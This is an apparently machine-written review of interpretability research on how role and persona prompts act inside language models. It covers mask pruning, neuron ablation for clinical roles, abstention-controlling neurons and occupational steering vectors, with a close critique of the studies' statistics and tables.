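Suppose an output has four weights, 0.5, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.8, and the mask keeps two. On texts by introverts, the inputs average 1, 4, 2 and 0.5, so the scores are 0.5, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.4 and the mask keeps the first two weights. On texts by extraverts, the inputs average 1, 1, 2 and 2. The scores are now 0.5, 0.2, 0.2 and 1.6, so the mask keeps the first and last weights.

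This scoring rule comes from an existing pruning method called Wanda. Ye and colleagues also used a variant based on another method, SparseGPT, which accounts for how much the inputs vary. For opposed personas, such as power-seeking and power-rejecting, they added contrastive pruning, which scores weights by how differently the two personas activate their inputs and assigns each weight to only one of the two masks. Because the method itself separates these masks, their separation is not evidence that the model separates the personas.

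The table shows accuracy in Llama-3-8B on three tests of AI behaviour. The retrieval method adds relevant examples of the persona to the prompt.

| Method | Power-seeking | Wealth-seeking | Hallucination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 45.5% | 47.5% | 63.5% |
| Retrieval | 52.5% | 59.0% | 72.5% |
| Pruning, Wanda | 57.0% | 64.0% | 86.0% |
| Pruning, SparseGPT | 59.5% | 65.5% | 87.5% |
| Contrastive pruning, Wanda | 58.5% | 69.5% | 94.0% |
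| Contrastive pruning, SparseGPT | 60.5% | 66.0% | 96.0% |
| Fine-tuning | 69.5% | 71.5% | 98.5% |

Pruning did better than prompting on every test, and fine-tuning did best. But the prompting baseline was very weak. The power and wealth questions appear to offer two answers each, so guessing would score about 50 percent, and prompting scored slightly less. This may be because the models had little training in following instructions. The Llama-2-13B results in the same comparison come from a base model, and the Llama-3-8B results may too.

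The baseline has a more serious problem in the role-play test, where models chose the answer that fitted a character from a film, play or television series. The prompting scores for Llama-2-13B and Llama-3-8B are identical to two decimal places on all five scripts, from 18.37 percent on *Friends* to 42.11 percent on *Sherlock*. Ye and colleagues do not explain this. Someone may have copied one row into the other, or both models may have ignored the role and always picked the same option.

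The methods also seem to have been tested on different numbers of questions. On *The Big Bang Theory*, the prompting score of 29.55 percent fits 13 correct answers out of 44. One pruning score, 52.94 percent, is impossible with 44 questions but fits 18 out of 34. Pruning's large advantage over prompting in this test is therefore unreliable.

### Nearly identical masks

Ye and colleagues also compared masks for opposite Myers–Briggs personality types in Llama-2-13B. On average, the masks differed by 1.34 percent between introversion and extraversion, 1.08 percent between feeling and thinking, 0.76 percent between judging and perceiving, and 0.75 percent between intuition and sensing. The masks differed slightly more in MLP layers than in attention layers.

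Most of each subnetwork is therefore common to both personalities. The shared part probably includes the weights needed to write any coherent text. In a model with 13 billion parameters, though, 0.75 to 1.34 percent is roughly 100 to 170 million weights, which could have a considerable effect.

The masks did carry some information about personality. In the best setting, which deleted 60 percent of the weights, the pruned model showed the intended type in 75 percent of cases. General damage from pruning could not make the same model more introverted with one mask and more extraverted with another. But two random samples of text from the same personality type would also produce slightly different masks. Ye and colleagues do not report how different, so it is unclear how much of the 0.75 to 1.34 percent difference reflects personality.

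These numbers measure difference and Murugan's 21.3 percent measures similarity, so they can't be compared directly. If the 1.34 percent is the share of all weights on which two masks disagree, and each mask keeps 40 percent of the weights, then 39.33 percent of the weights are in both masks and 40.67 percent are in at least one. The Jaccard index, which is the ratio of these two shares, would then be 0.97.

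Even after this conversion, 0.97 and 0.213 are consistent, because the same weights can activate different features on different prompts, such as a "sauce" feature on one and a "contract" feature on another. Two personas could therefore use exactly the same weights and have no active features in common.

The two measures also have different chance levels. Two random sets of 1,000 features have an index close to 0. Two random masks that each keep a share k of the weights have an expected index of k / (2 − k), which is 0.25 when k is 40 percent and 0.43 when k is 60 percent. An index of 0.25 would therefore mean substantial overlap between sets of active features, but only chance overlap between masks that keep 40 percent of the weights.

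Ye and colleagues report an index of 0.40 between the Wanda masks for power-seeking and wealth-seeking, but they do not give the share of weights kept, so the index could be above or below chance. It is also far lower than the 0.97 for introversion and extraversion, even though seeking power and seeking wealth are related while introversion and extraversion are opposites. The difference probably comes more from how the researchers made or compared the masks than from the personas.

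### Whether a prompt uses the subnetwork

An isolated subnetwork can produce a persona even if a role prompt produces that persona in a different way. Suppose one weight adds 2 to the logit of a power-seeking answer and another subtracts 2. Deleting the second weight makes that answer more likely. A role prompt could have the same effect without removing either weight, by strengthening the input to the first.

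Ye and colleagues offer some causal evidence from Llama-3-8B. They used a mask to delete weights from the model for INFP, a personality type described as introverted, intuitive, feeling and perceiving, and then restored the deleted weights one matrix at a time. Restoring an MLP matrix in layer 3 changed the ratio of perceiving to judging answers from 15–4 to 6–13, while restoring an attention matrix in layer 0 changed it only to 17–2. So deletions in some layers affect the pruned model's answers much more than deletions in others. The experiment did not use a role prompt, so it does not show which weights the full model would use to follow one.

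A direct test would give the full model prompts such as "You are an introvert" and "You are an extravert", then delete only the weights unique to the introvert mask and repeat the prompts. If these weights belong to an introvert pathway, the introvert prompt should lose much more of its effect than the extravert prompt. Switching off the neurons that respond to a role prompt comes closer to this test.

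## Switching off the neurons that respond to a role

Liang, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *Dissecting Role Cognition in Medical LLMs via Neuronal Ablation*, switched off the neurons that responded to different clinical roles and found no sign of separate pathways. Huang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Role-Sensitive Neurons*, found a small set of neurons that strongly affects whether a model answers a question or expresses uncertainty. Both results can be true, because a role might make a model more likely to answer without changing its knowledge.

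### Zeroing a role's own neurons and another role's

Liang and colleagues ran the experiment on Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. They used three sets of medical multiple-choice questions: MedQA (1,273 questions), MedMCQA (4,183) and the medical subjects in MMLU (1,083). All the roles were doctors or doctors in training, such as a medical student, a resident and a surgeon. Each role prompt combined the role's name with background or guidance on how to behave. For comparison, the models also answered when given no role and when given an unrelated sentence, such as "This is a sentence."

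The researchers found and switched off a role's neurons in four steps:

1. Run the model with and without the role prompt. In each layer, average the output over all tokens and take the absolute difference between the two averages for every entry.

2. Choose the four layers with the largest average difference.

3. In each of those layers, select the 5 percent of entries with the largest differences.

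4. Set the selected entries to zero at every token while the model answers.

These "neurons" are entries in a layer's output vector, not the units inside an MLP layer that the word usually refers to. Qwen2.5-7B has 3,584 entries per layer, so its mask zeroes about 179 of them in each of four layers. Zeroing an entry erases everything that earlier layers added to it.

The key comparison is between a role's own mask and another role's mask. Suppose the student mask lowers accuracy by 6 percentage points for the student role and 5 for the resident role, while the resident mask lowers it by 3 and 2. The student role loses more accuracy from its own mask than from the resident mask, but only because the student mask does more damage to both roles. The drops from the roles' own masks total 8 points (6 + 2), and so do the drops from the swapped masks (5 + 3). If the roles used separate pathways,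 the total for their own masks should be clearly larger.

### Every mask did similar damage

Even without masking, a doctor role changed accuracy on MedQA and MedMCQA by at most about 2 points compared with no role or the unrelated sentence. This held in Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 72 billion parameters and in the much larger GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1. More senior roles did not consistently improve accuracy. In Qwen2.5-72B, accuracy on MedQA was 72.3 percent with the medical student role and 70.7 percent with the expert doctor role.

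Masking then lowered accuracy by similar amounts for different roles. In the 32-billion-parameter model on MedQA, accuracy fell by 0.060 for the medical student, 0.051 for the resident and 0.046 for a Chinese doctor, or about 76, 65 and 59 questions. Swapping the student and resident masks made no significant difference in the 14-billion-parameter (p = 0.317) or 32-billion-parameter model (p = 0.362). Liang and colleagues report no p-value for this swap in the 7-billion-parameter model, the only small one of the three.

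They conclude that the model uses the same reasoning pathway for every clinical role and that role prompts mainly change its style. But a non-significant result does not show that two effects are equal. Their McNemar's test uses only the questions that the model gets right under one mask and wrong under the other. The p-value would be 0.317 if 6 such questions favoured one mask and 3 the other, but also if the numbers were 105 and 91.

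The test could also miss a fairly large difference between the masks. If the two masks led to different results on a tenth of the MedQA questions, the gap in correct answers would have to be about 22 questions, or 1.7 points, to be statistically significant. The masks lower accuracy by only about 5 points in total, so the test could miss a role-specific effect that accounts for a third of that drop.

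Accuracy is also the wrong thing to measure here. If a role prompt does not change accuracy, removing its influence shouldn't either, because the model would answer as it does without a role. The 5-point loss therefore probably comes from general damage to the model. Liang and colleagues ran a control that zeroed random entries in the same layers, but do not discuss how its results compare. A more informative test would measure something the role does change, such as how often the model suggests asking a supervisor when prompted to be a medical student.

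### A table that contradicts the text

Before the main experiment, Liang and colleagues varied the number of layers and the share of entries they masked. These are the drops in accuracy they reported for MedQA.

| Layers masked | 3% of entries | 5% of entries | 10% of entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.457 | 0.460 | 0.493 |
| 6 | 0.427 | 0.436 | 0.518 |
| 8 | 0.512 | 0.528 | 0.547 |

The main experiment masked 5 percent of entries in four layers. The table gives 0.460 for that setting, but the text reports drops of about 0.05. The paper does not name the model used for the table. If the table's values are drops, it cannot be the 7-billion-parameter model, because *Disentangling Reasoning and Knowledge in Medical Large Language Models* (2025) reports that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct answers 51.3 percent of MedQA questions correctly, which is less than the 54.7 points it would have to lose. Even Qwen2.5-72B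 would fall to about 17 percent, below the 25 percent expected from guessing. A badly damaged model can score that low if it stops giving readable answers, but damage that severe would not fit the small drops reported in the text.

The table's values may instead be the accuracy that remained after masking. In the 7-billion-parameter model, a remaining accuracy of 46.0 percent on MedQA would mean a drop of 5.3 points, close to the drops given in the text. On MedMCQA, the table's 0.502 would mean a remaining accuracy of 50.2 percent, 4.2 points below the 54.4 percent that *Disentangling Reasoning and Knowledge* reports.

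On this reading, however, accuracy would mostly rise as the researchers masked more entries, and the strongest mask would leave the model about 3 points more accurate than it was with no mask. That would contradict Liang and colleagues, who cite the table as evidence that stronger masking does more harm. Whichever reading is right, the table is poor evidence that the masks worked as intended.

### What the masks select

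Averaging over all tokens can hide the most relevant differences. Suppose a 30-token role prompt comes before a 170-token question. One entry is 3 at every role token and 1 at every question token. Adding the role prompt raises its average from 1.0 to 1.3 without changing its value at any question token. A second entry is 1 at every token, except that the role prompt raises it to 11 at the last token, where the model produces its answer. Its average rises by only 0.05. The method would rank the first entry far above the second, even though the second is much more likely to carry the role's influence on the answer.

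The selected entries may also respond to any added text. A useful control would have been to mask entries that respond to "This is a sentence.", but Liang and colleagues do not report doing this. The student and resident prompts both add a description of a medical job, so comparing each with no role will tend to select entries that respond to both. Their masks could then be nearly the same, and swapping them would hardly matter. Liang and colleagues do not report how much the masks overlap. Comparing the student prompt directly with the resident prompt would have been more likely to select entries that distinguish the two.

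Even with a better method, the student and resident roles might share a pathway that a lawyer role does not use. The researchers chose roles that suit their question, whether a model imitates the different ways junior and senior doctors reason. These roles provide much less evidence about whether a model has separate pathways for doctors and lawyers.

Own and swapped masks can reveal specialized neurons when they exist. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) studied 46 tasks in language, formal reasoning, social reasoning and physical reasoning, using six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. For each task, they prepared pairs of problems with a small difference that changed the answer, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. They scored every MLP neuron by multiplying the change in its activation between the two problems by the sensitivity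 of the answer to that neuron. They then disrupted the 0.1 percent of neurons with the highest scores.

Disrupting the neurons for one task lowered accuracy by 25.9 points on other tasks of the same kind but only 2.5 points on tasks of a different kind. For language tasks, the figures were 20.4 and less than 0.5. Han and colleagues chose neurons by their estimated effect on the answer and measured an ability that those neurons should support, whereas Liang and colleagues did neither. The tasks also differed from each other much more than two kinds of doctor do. A small model might not show the same separation between tasks, and even a clear separation would not mean that roles have separate neurons.

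### Why the activations look alike

Liang and colleagues also compared the activations directly. They used centered kernel alignment (CKA), the measure Usama and Chang applied to system prompts. For one role, the researcher subtracts the average activation and then calculates the similarity between the activations for every pair of questions. This gives a table K. A second role gives a table L, and CKA is the cosine between the two:

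CKA = (sum of K × L over all matching entries) / (length of K × length of L)

In Qwen2.5-14B, CKA between doctor roles ranged from 0.96 to 1.00. Questions that produced similar activations under one doctor role therefore also produced similar activations under the others.

But CKA cannot detect a role's effect if the role shifts the activations in the same direction and by the same amount on every question. Suppose an activation is a single number, with values of 1, 2 and 4 on three questions under one role and 11, 12 and 14 under another. CKA subtracts each set's average, which makes the two sets identical, so the result is exactly 1.

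The silhouette score has a different weakness. For each activation, the score is (b − a) divided by the larger of a and b, where a is the average distance to others in its cluster and b is the average distance to the nearest other cluster. If a is 4.3 and b is 5, the score is 0.14, which means the clusters overlap heavily. In Qwen2.5-14B, every clinical role scored between 0.12 and 0.14, compared with 0.11 for no role and for the unrelated sentence.

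K-means produced the clusters by grouping nearby points without using the role labels. A question about a broken hip and one about a heart drug may produce very different activations whatever the role, so the clusters could reflect subject matter. Subtracting each question's average activation across all roles would make differences between roles easier to see.

In a third comparison, the researchers examined each layer separately. They averaged the activations over tokens, converted the result into something like a probability distribution, and measured the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the distributions with and without a role. This is the average KL divergence of the two distributions from their midpoint. In the 32-billion-parameter model, the differences were largest in about the first 25 layers and faded after layer 35.

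Liang and colleagues infer that the role does not reach the model's deeper reasoning, which seems to conflict with other studies that found persona features in late layers. The task may explain part of this difference, because a model that chooses option B both as a doctor and as a student needs the same next token each time, so its late layers should differ less. The measure may also exaggerate the fading. Liang and colleagues do not say how they converted activations, which can be negative, into probabilities. If they used the softmax function, a few very large entries would take almost all the probability under both prompts and hide changes in the rest.

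### Neurons that affect whether a model answers

Huang and colleagues tested the instruction-tuned versions of Llama3-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen3-8B on MMLU-E, their version of MMLU. It adds a fifth option, "I am not sure", which lets the model decline to answer. After the question, the prompt assigns a role such as "an honest anatomy expert" or "an honest non anatomy expert".

Without the fifth option, roles changed the models' confidence (the probability of the most likely answer) more consistently than their accuracy. On business ethics questions, Mistral's accuracy was 62 percent both as a non-expert and as an expert, but its confidence rose from 71.5 to 78.3 percent. On college medicine questions, Llama's accuracy fell from 69.9 to 69.4 percent, while its confidence rose from 68.1 to 71.3 percent.

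To find the neurons responsible, Huang and colleagues compared activations under expert and non-expert prompts. The two sets were nearly identical in early layers, diverged in the middle layers and became more similar again later. They selected about 0.5 percent of the entries in the middle layers, those with the largest absolute differences, and added a multiple of each difference to the model's activations:

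h ← h + α × (average expert activation − average non-expert activation)

The added vector is zero at all other entries. If the difference at a selected entry is −0.8 and α is 4, the intervention adds −3.2. A negative α pushes the model towards the non-expert. In a layer with 4,096 entries, as in Llama3-8B, 0.5 percent is about 20 entries.

The table shows the effect on Llama3-8B in MMLU-E.

| Condition | Answered correctly | Chose "I am not sure" | Accuracy when answering |
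|---|---|---|---|
| Non-expert | 38.7% | 44.8% | 69.3% |
| Non-expert, α = 4 | 63.2% | 3.7% | 65.5% |
| Expert | 63.0% | 6.9% | 67.2% |

With the intervention, the model answered almost every question in the non-expert role, and its overall results came close to those in the expert role. The share of questions it answered rose by about 41 percentage points and the share it answered correctly rose by nearly 25, so it got roughly 60 percent of the additional answers right. Guessing among four options would get about 25 percent right, so the model had often declined questions in the non-expert role that it already had the knowledge to answer.

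If the added vector only made the letter E less likely, that could explain the table, but not the effects in tests without an option E. The same intervention raised confidence in ordinary multiple-choice answers. It also raised the model's average rating of its own willingness to reason from about 4.9 to 7.6 on a scale from 0 to 9.

The evidence from longer answers is weaker. On 300 arithmetic word problems, the researchers added the vector only at the last prompt token and let the model write freely. They then calculated a confidence ratio, which compares assertive expressions such as "therefore" with hedges and self-corrections. In Llama, the ratio rose from 1.08 to 1.37, but the number of hedges also rose, from 13 to 22. The ratio increased because the model used more expressions such as "therefore" and "just", which can also reflect a more formulaic style. In Qwen3-8B, hedges and self-corrections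 fell, but the ratio rose only from 0.31 to 0.33.

### Other wordings and other roles

The intervention also worked with prompts other than the one used to identify the neurons. Huang and colleagues tried a plain instruction format and a chat format with the role in the system message. In Llama3-8B, setting α to 4 reduced the non-expert's abstention rate from 53.8 to 8.3 percent in the first format and from 18.0 to 0.3 percent in the second.

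The format also had a large effect. Within each format, the model answered more often as the expert than as the non-expert, but it abstained more often as the expert in the plain format (22.9 percent of questions) than as the non-expert in the chat format.

The same neurons affected other roles and subjects. On science questions from the ARC benchmark, Llama abstained 36.5 percent of the time as "an honest person" and 28.8 percent as a student. With α at 4, both rates fell below 0.2 percent, and accuracy rose to about 81 percent in both roles, from 52.6 percent as an honest person and 60.4 percent as a student. The intervention was less effective on Mistral, which still abstained on 44.7 percent of questions as a non-expert, down from 73.9 percent.

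These neurons work across roles and subjects, not just for one profession. They also raise confidence when the prompt simply describes the model as "confident" or "unconfident". This suggests a general mechanism for confidence that many kinds of prompt can influence. It also fits the finding by Luz de Araujo and colleagues that a persona's level of education affected accuracy more than its exact field.

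The method was likely to find neurons linked to expertise and confidence, because telling a model that it is an honest non-expert and then offering "I am not sure" as an answer comes close to asking it to abstain. Comparing a chef role with a lawyer role might have selected quite different neurons. The name "role-sensitive neurons" is therefore broader than the evidence, which mainly concerns expertise and confidence.

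The study also doesn't show that these neurons alone control abstention. Selecting neurons with a statistical test for consistent differences worked almost as well, and changing the whole layer reduced abstention even further. With α at 4, the changes are also four times as large as the average difference between the two roles. The neurons can control abstention when a researcher amplifies them, but the effect of a role prompt at its normal strength may also depend on many other neurons.

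### Base models and false certainty

Huang and colleagues also asked whether instruction tuning creates this mechanism or strengthens one that already exists. They added the vector from each instruction-tuned model to the corresponding base model. The results are for the non-expert role.

| Base model | Abstention, unchanged | With its own vector | With the tuned model's vector | Accuracy, unchanged → tuned model's vector |
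|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 61.2% | 42.6% | 7.4% | 20.7% → 47.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 94.9% | 84.4% | 23.6% | 3.3% → 34.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 18.3% | 0.8% | 0.1% | 57.0% → 68.0% |

The vector from the tuned model worked better in all three cases. The researchers conclude that the mechanism comes from pre-training and that tuning makes its signal clearer. The base models respond to the vector, so they must already have at least some of the later machinery. But the experiment does not show that they use it the same way when they process a role prompt, and the base models' own vectors had much weaker effects in Llama and Mistral.

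More confidence did not always mean better answers. With no role and no option to abstain, setting α to 4 lowered Llama's accuracy on MMLU from 67.4 to 66.4 percent and on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, from 51.0 to 46.0 percent. Some reasoning scores improved slightly. The paper's text reports a 12.1 percent gain on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, but its table shows gains of 0.9 points in Llama and 2.2 in Qwen3-8B.

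The clearest case of false certainty was Mistral-7B. On the harder benchmark MMLU-Pro, amplifying the neurons sharply reduced the entropy of its answers while its accuracy fell from 31.7 to 28.3 percent. Entropy measures how evenly a model spreads probability over the options, so it falls as probability concentrates on one of them. With four options, it is 1.39 nats when each gets 25 percent and 0.17 nats when one gets 97 percent and the others get 1 percent each.

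Huang and colleagues suggest that Mistral lacked the knowledge to benefit from more confidence. That may be part of the reason, but Llama3-8B did not have much more knowledge. It scored 36.1 percent on the same benchmark, and the intervention raised its score to 37.8 percent.

Reducing confidence did not reliably help either. With α at −4, accuracy on FACTOR, a test of factual consistency, rose slightly in Llama and Mistral but fell from 75.8 to 69.4 percent in Qwen3-8B.

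### Willingness to answer and knowledge

Experiments on larger models, without roles, also separate willingness to answer from knowledge. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) averaged Gemma 3 27B's activations on questions where it was confident and subtracted the average for questions where it was not. The model had answered every question in both sets correctly, so the resulting vector did not simply separate right answers from wrong ones.

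They then added or subtracted this vector on 500 other questions. Going from the strongest subtraction to the strongest addition reduced abstention from 66.5 to 7.0 percent, while accuracy on the questions the model answered fell only from 59.2 to 53.7 percent. As in Llama3-8B, the model could correctly answer many questions that it would otherwise have declined.

The vector mainly changed the model's confidence by moving probability from abstaining to the real answers. Kumaran and colleagues attribute 67 percent of the effect to this change and 26 percent to a change in how confident the model had to be before it answered. "Willingness" could mean either, and Huang and colleagues do not separate the two as clearly.

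*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) found that Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B represent whether they will keep an answer differently from whether the answer is right. The model first answered a question and was told only afterwards that it could withdraw the answer. Its activations just after answering already predicted whether it would do so. The direction in the activations that separated kept answers from withdrawn ones was roughly perpendicular to the direction that separated right answers from wrong ones.

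The separation is not complete, since the models withdrew wrong answers more often than right ones, but a role could still change one without the other. *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* (2025) found a similar pattern in Llama-3-70B, GPT-4o and Claude 3. The models gave much higher confidence estimates for expert roles than for laypeople, while their accuracy stayed fairly steady.

### How both results can hold

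A role can change how often a model abstains without changing its accuracy on an ordinary exam. Suppose answer A has a logit of 1.2, answer B has 0.4 and "I am not sure" has 1.5, so the model abstains. If an expert role adds 0.5 to both real answers, A rises to 1.7 and the model chooses it. Without the "I am not sure" option, the model would choose A with or without the role. Liang and colleagues used exams without that option, so an effect on willingness to answer could not have appeared in their accuracy scores.

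Shared neurons would also explain why swapping the masks made no difference. If the student and resident roles both influence confidence through the same neurons, either mask should affect both roles. However, Qwen is the only model family that both studies tested, and neither study checked whether the masked entries overlap with the neurons that affect abstention. Researchers could add "I am not sure" as an answer option in the medical exams and repeat the masking in Qwen2.5-7B. If the roles act through a shared confidence mechanism, both masks should bring the student's and the resident's abstention rates closer to the rate with no role.

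Clinical roles can matter more when the answer depends on judging risk. Abdullahi, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Paradox*, asked five medical models with 7 to 72 billion parameters whether patients should stay at home, seek routine care or seek emergency care. The smallest was a version of Qwen2.5-7B with further medical training. Compared with no role, giving the models the role of emergency physician or emergency nurse raised accuracy by up to about 20 points on emergency cases but typically lowered it by about 10 points on primary-care cases.

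These opposite effects make sense if the role mainly makes the model more likely to recommend emergency care. In the smallest model, medical roles raised the share of patients it sent to emergency care by up to 21 percentage points. That shift improves its recommendations for stroke patients but worsens them for patients with colds, even if its medical knowledge stays the same. In a mixed set of cases, the gains and losses can largely cancel out, as they can in an exam score.

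The role might work simply through the word "emergency", which appears in both the role and one of the answers. Testing a primary-care doctor would help separate the effect of the role from that of the word, but Abdullahi and colleagues did not do this. They did compare bold and cautious emergency physicians. With the cautious version, two models, including the smallest, sent more patients to emergency care than with the bold one, while two others sent fewer.

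## Occupational roles as directions in activation space

Huang and colleagues steered models by changing a small share of the entries in their middle layers. A role vector uses every entry. In its simplest form, it is the average activation with a role prompt minus the average activation without one:

v = mean(h with the role prompt) − mean(h without it)

Suppose each activation consists of two numbers, and the average activation is (5, 3) with the prompt "You are a lawyer" and (4, 3) without it. The lawyer vector is the difference, (1, 0). To steer the model, a researcher leaves out the role prompt and adds a multiple of this vector to the residual stream while the model generates text.

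If a model represents a role as a stable direction, repeated measurements should give nearly the same vector, different roles should give different vectors, and adding the vector should make the model act in the role.

### Vectors built from a role's questions

In *Can Role Vectors Affect LLM Behaviour?*, Potertì, Seveso and Mercorio (2025) built vectors for 29 roles in seven instruction-tuned models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. For each role, another language model wrote 128 requests that such a person might make. The role vector was the average activation on these requests minus the average on 128 general ones. Because the vectors came from these requests and not from role prompts, the chemist vector reflects the subject of chemistry at least as much as the role of a chemist.

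This gave many candidate vectors per role, one for each layer and token position. The researchers tested each candidate on MMLU questions from the role's field. They kept the one that raised accuracy most when they added it to the activations, provided that accuracy did not rise when they removed it. Removing a vector means subtracting each activation's component along it. For example, removing (1, 0) changes the activation (5, 3) to (0, 3).

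The table shows some results for Gemma-2-9B with a vector added. The changes are relative, so the mathematician vector's 9.5 percent gain in mathematics is a rise in accuracy from about 29 to 32 percent.

| Vector added | Mathematics | Medicine | Law | Natural science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematician | +9.5% | +4.2% | +0.7% | +2.2% |
| Nurse | +16.7% | +2.4% | −1.4% | +6.7% |
| Lawyer | −3.6% | −1.2% | +1.4% | −0.6% |
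| Biologist | +10.7% | +3.6% | +2.2% | +11.2% |

The nurse vector helped more with mathematics than the mathematician vector did, and more than it helped with medicine. Potertì and colleagues suggest that role vectors may also improve performance in general, for example by helping the model stick to the task. That would explain the gains in unrelated fields, but it would mean that much of the effect does not come from the role.

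The numbers also do not fit the paper's description of them as test results. The unmodified model would get about 25 of the 87 mathematics test questions right, so one more correct answer would be a gain of 4 percent. Yet some of the reported changes are only 1.2 percent, which would fit one answer out of 84, about the number the model would get right on all 287 mathematics questions. The other subjects show the same pattern. The results therefore probably include the questions used to choose the vectors, which would inflate the gains in each role's own field.

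MedQA, a separate medical benchmark, avoids this problem. Five medical vectors raised Gemma-2-9B's accuracy on it from 52 percent to between 53.6 and 55.0 percent. The researchers report no MedQA results for non-medical vectors, so the gain may not be specific to medical roles.

Removing the directions had erratic effects. In Gemma-2-9B, removing the politician direction raised accuracy in mathematics from about 29 to 43 percent. In Llama-3.1-8B, the dentist direction was evidently important for much more than dentistry, since removing it lowered accuracy from 71 to 21 percent in medicine and from 64 to 23 percent in economics, about the level of guessing.

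To test what the vectors represent, the researchers also asked each model "What does ♦ represent?" while adding a vector at triple strength. Another language model judged whether the answer related to the role's field. Only 6 to 30 percent of the vectors that had improved accuracy passed this test, depending on the model, so most of them did not clearly express the role.

Potertì and colleagues conclude that changing activations has a greater impact than persona prompts. But they did not test any role prompts, and relied on Zheng and colleagues' finding that personas do not improve accuracy. They also chose each vector from many candidates using questions with known answers, an advantage ordinary role prompts don't have. A fair comparison would test both methods on the same models with the same amount of tuning.

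### Ninety questions for six occupations

Sampedro Mazon and colleagues made this comparison, and they measured how well the model acted in the role instead of its accuracy. They used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with six roles: a lawyer specializing in mergers and acquisitions, a professor of corporate law, a general professor, an administrative assistant, an athlete and a cashier. Every role answered the same 90 questions, of which 15 came from each role's field. They built each vector in four steps:

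1. Have the model answer every question twice, once with the role prompt and once with its default prompt, and average the activations over each answer.

2. Ask another language model to score how well each role answer fits the role, from 0 to 3. Discard answers that score below 2 or are incoherent.

3. For each question, subtract the default activation from the role activation.

4. Average these differences, giving more weight to answers with higher scores. Count the 15 questions from the role's own field as much as the other 75 combined.

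The third step removes much of the question's subject matter. Suppose a question about contracts gives the activations (9, 4) with the lawyer prompt and (8, 4) by default, and one about cooking gives (2, 7) and (1, 7). The activations differ greatly between the two questions, but both questions give the same lawyer vector, (1, 0).

The researchers repeated the whole process 30 times for each role. When the model sampled its answers at random, two vectors for the same role had an average cosine of 0.90 to 0.98 in Qwen and 0.91 to 0.97 in Llama, depending on the role and temperature. Averages of two random halves of the 30 vectors agreed even better, with cosines of at least 0.993. That figure adds little, because averaging removes noise. If vectors differ only by random noise and any two have a cosine of c, then two averages of n vectors have an expected cosine of about

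c / (c + (1 − c)/n)

For c = 0.90 and n = 15, this is already 0.993.

The roles were also distinct. Each role had 30 vectors, and every vector was closer to the average of its own role's other vectors than to the average for any other role. The corporate lawyer and the corporate law professor are a hard test, because both know corporate law and differ mainly in their point of view. The angle between them was 49 to 53 degrees in Qwen, depending on the layer (cosine of about 0.60 to 0.66), and 37 degrees in Llama (about 0.80).

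The researchers built separate vectors from questions inside and outside each role's field to check that the vectors did not just represent a subject. In Qwen, the average cosine between the two kinds of vector was 0.79 when they came from the same role and 0.37 when they came from different roles. In Llama, it was 0.77 and 0.55. The occupation was recognizable even in vectors from unrelated questions, except for the cashier in Llama, where at one temperature only 10 percent of these vectors matched the right role.

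The trace may partly reflect vocabulary. The activations came from the model's own answers, and a model in the lawyer role may mention liability even in advice about training for a race. Llama's answers named the role, with phrases such as "As a corporate M&A lawyer", in 20 to 28 percent of the cases used for its vectors. When the researchers left these answers out, every vector still matched its own role, so naming the role does not explain the result, though other characteristic words might.

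### Why 30 repetitions do not test the wording

The 30 vectors for a role all came from the same role prompt, and only the randomly sampled answers changed. The high cosines therefore show that the measurement is reproducible, but not whether the vector depends heavily on the prompt's exact wording.

This also affects the comparison between roles. The prompts for the lawyer and the law professor differ in wording as well as role, and they describe in some detail how each person reasons. Some of the angle of about 50 degrees in Qwen could come from those descriptions. Sampedro Mazon and colleagues do not report rewording their role prompts, so there is no baseline angle between two independently written prompts for the same lawyer. If that angle were 10 degrees, most of the gap between the lawyer and the professor would come from the role, but if it were 45 degrees, wording alone could account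 for most of the gap.

Other studies vary the prompts but do not settle the question. Lu and colleagues used five system prompts for each role and pooled the answers into one vector. Pooling makes the vector depend less on any one wording, but it does not show how closely vectors from the separate prompts would agree.

*PERSONA* (2026) compared personality vectors for Llama-3-8B built from prompts that different language models had written. Steering with these vectors worked well on a personality test whichever model had written the prompts. This shows a robust effect on behaviour, but the vectors could still point in different directions. For example, if the test score depended only on the first number of a two-number activation, adding (1, 1) or (1, −1) would raise the score equally, even though the two vectors are perpendicular.

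### Steering with an occupation

Sampedro Mazon and colleagues then added each role vector at every token the model generated after the first. They did this at layers 19 to 21 in Qwen and layer 12 in Llama, and scaled the vector to a fraction of the typical activation length at that layer. In Qwen, the fraction was usually 0.3. A role prompt changes the activations by only about a tenth of their typical length, so steering made a change roughly three times as large.

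An answer counted as a success if it received the top score for the role and was coherent. The table gives the success rates for Qwen at a temperature of 1.

| Condition | All 540 answers | Questions in the role's field | Other questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No role | 9.3% | 18.9% | 7.3% |
| Role vector only | 32.0% | 55.6% | 27.3% |
| Role prompt only | 34.6% | 80.0% | 25.6% |
| Role prompt and vector | 42.4% | 80.0% | 34.9% |

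The vector more than tripled the success rate, while a random vector of the same length raised it by only 2.4 percentage points, not a reliable difference. The effect was specific to the role. Success on the intended role's criteria rose by 24.7 percentage points more than the average rise on the other five roles' criteria. A judge that did not know the intended role identified it in 36.9 percent of steered answers and 17.0 percent of unsteered ones, compared with the 16.7 percent expected from guessing among six roles.

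These results are good causal evidence that a role direction can shape Qwen's answers. The researchers added the vector at every token, which may be why it worked while Xu's insertion at the start of the answer failed.

Overall, the vector and the role prompt performed about equally at this temperature, and the prompt did better at lower ones. In the role's own field, the prompt led by 24.4 points. This may be because the prompt describes how the person reasons about that field, which a single average direction may not capture. Combining the two worked best, but it lowered average coherence from 95.3 to 91.7 out of 100.

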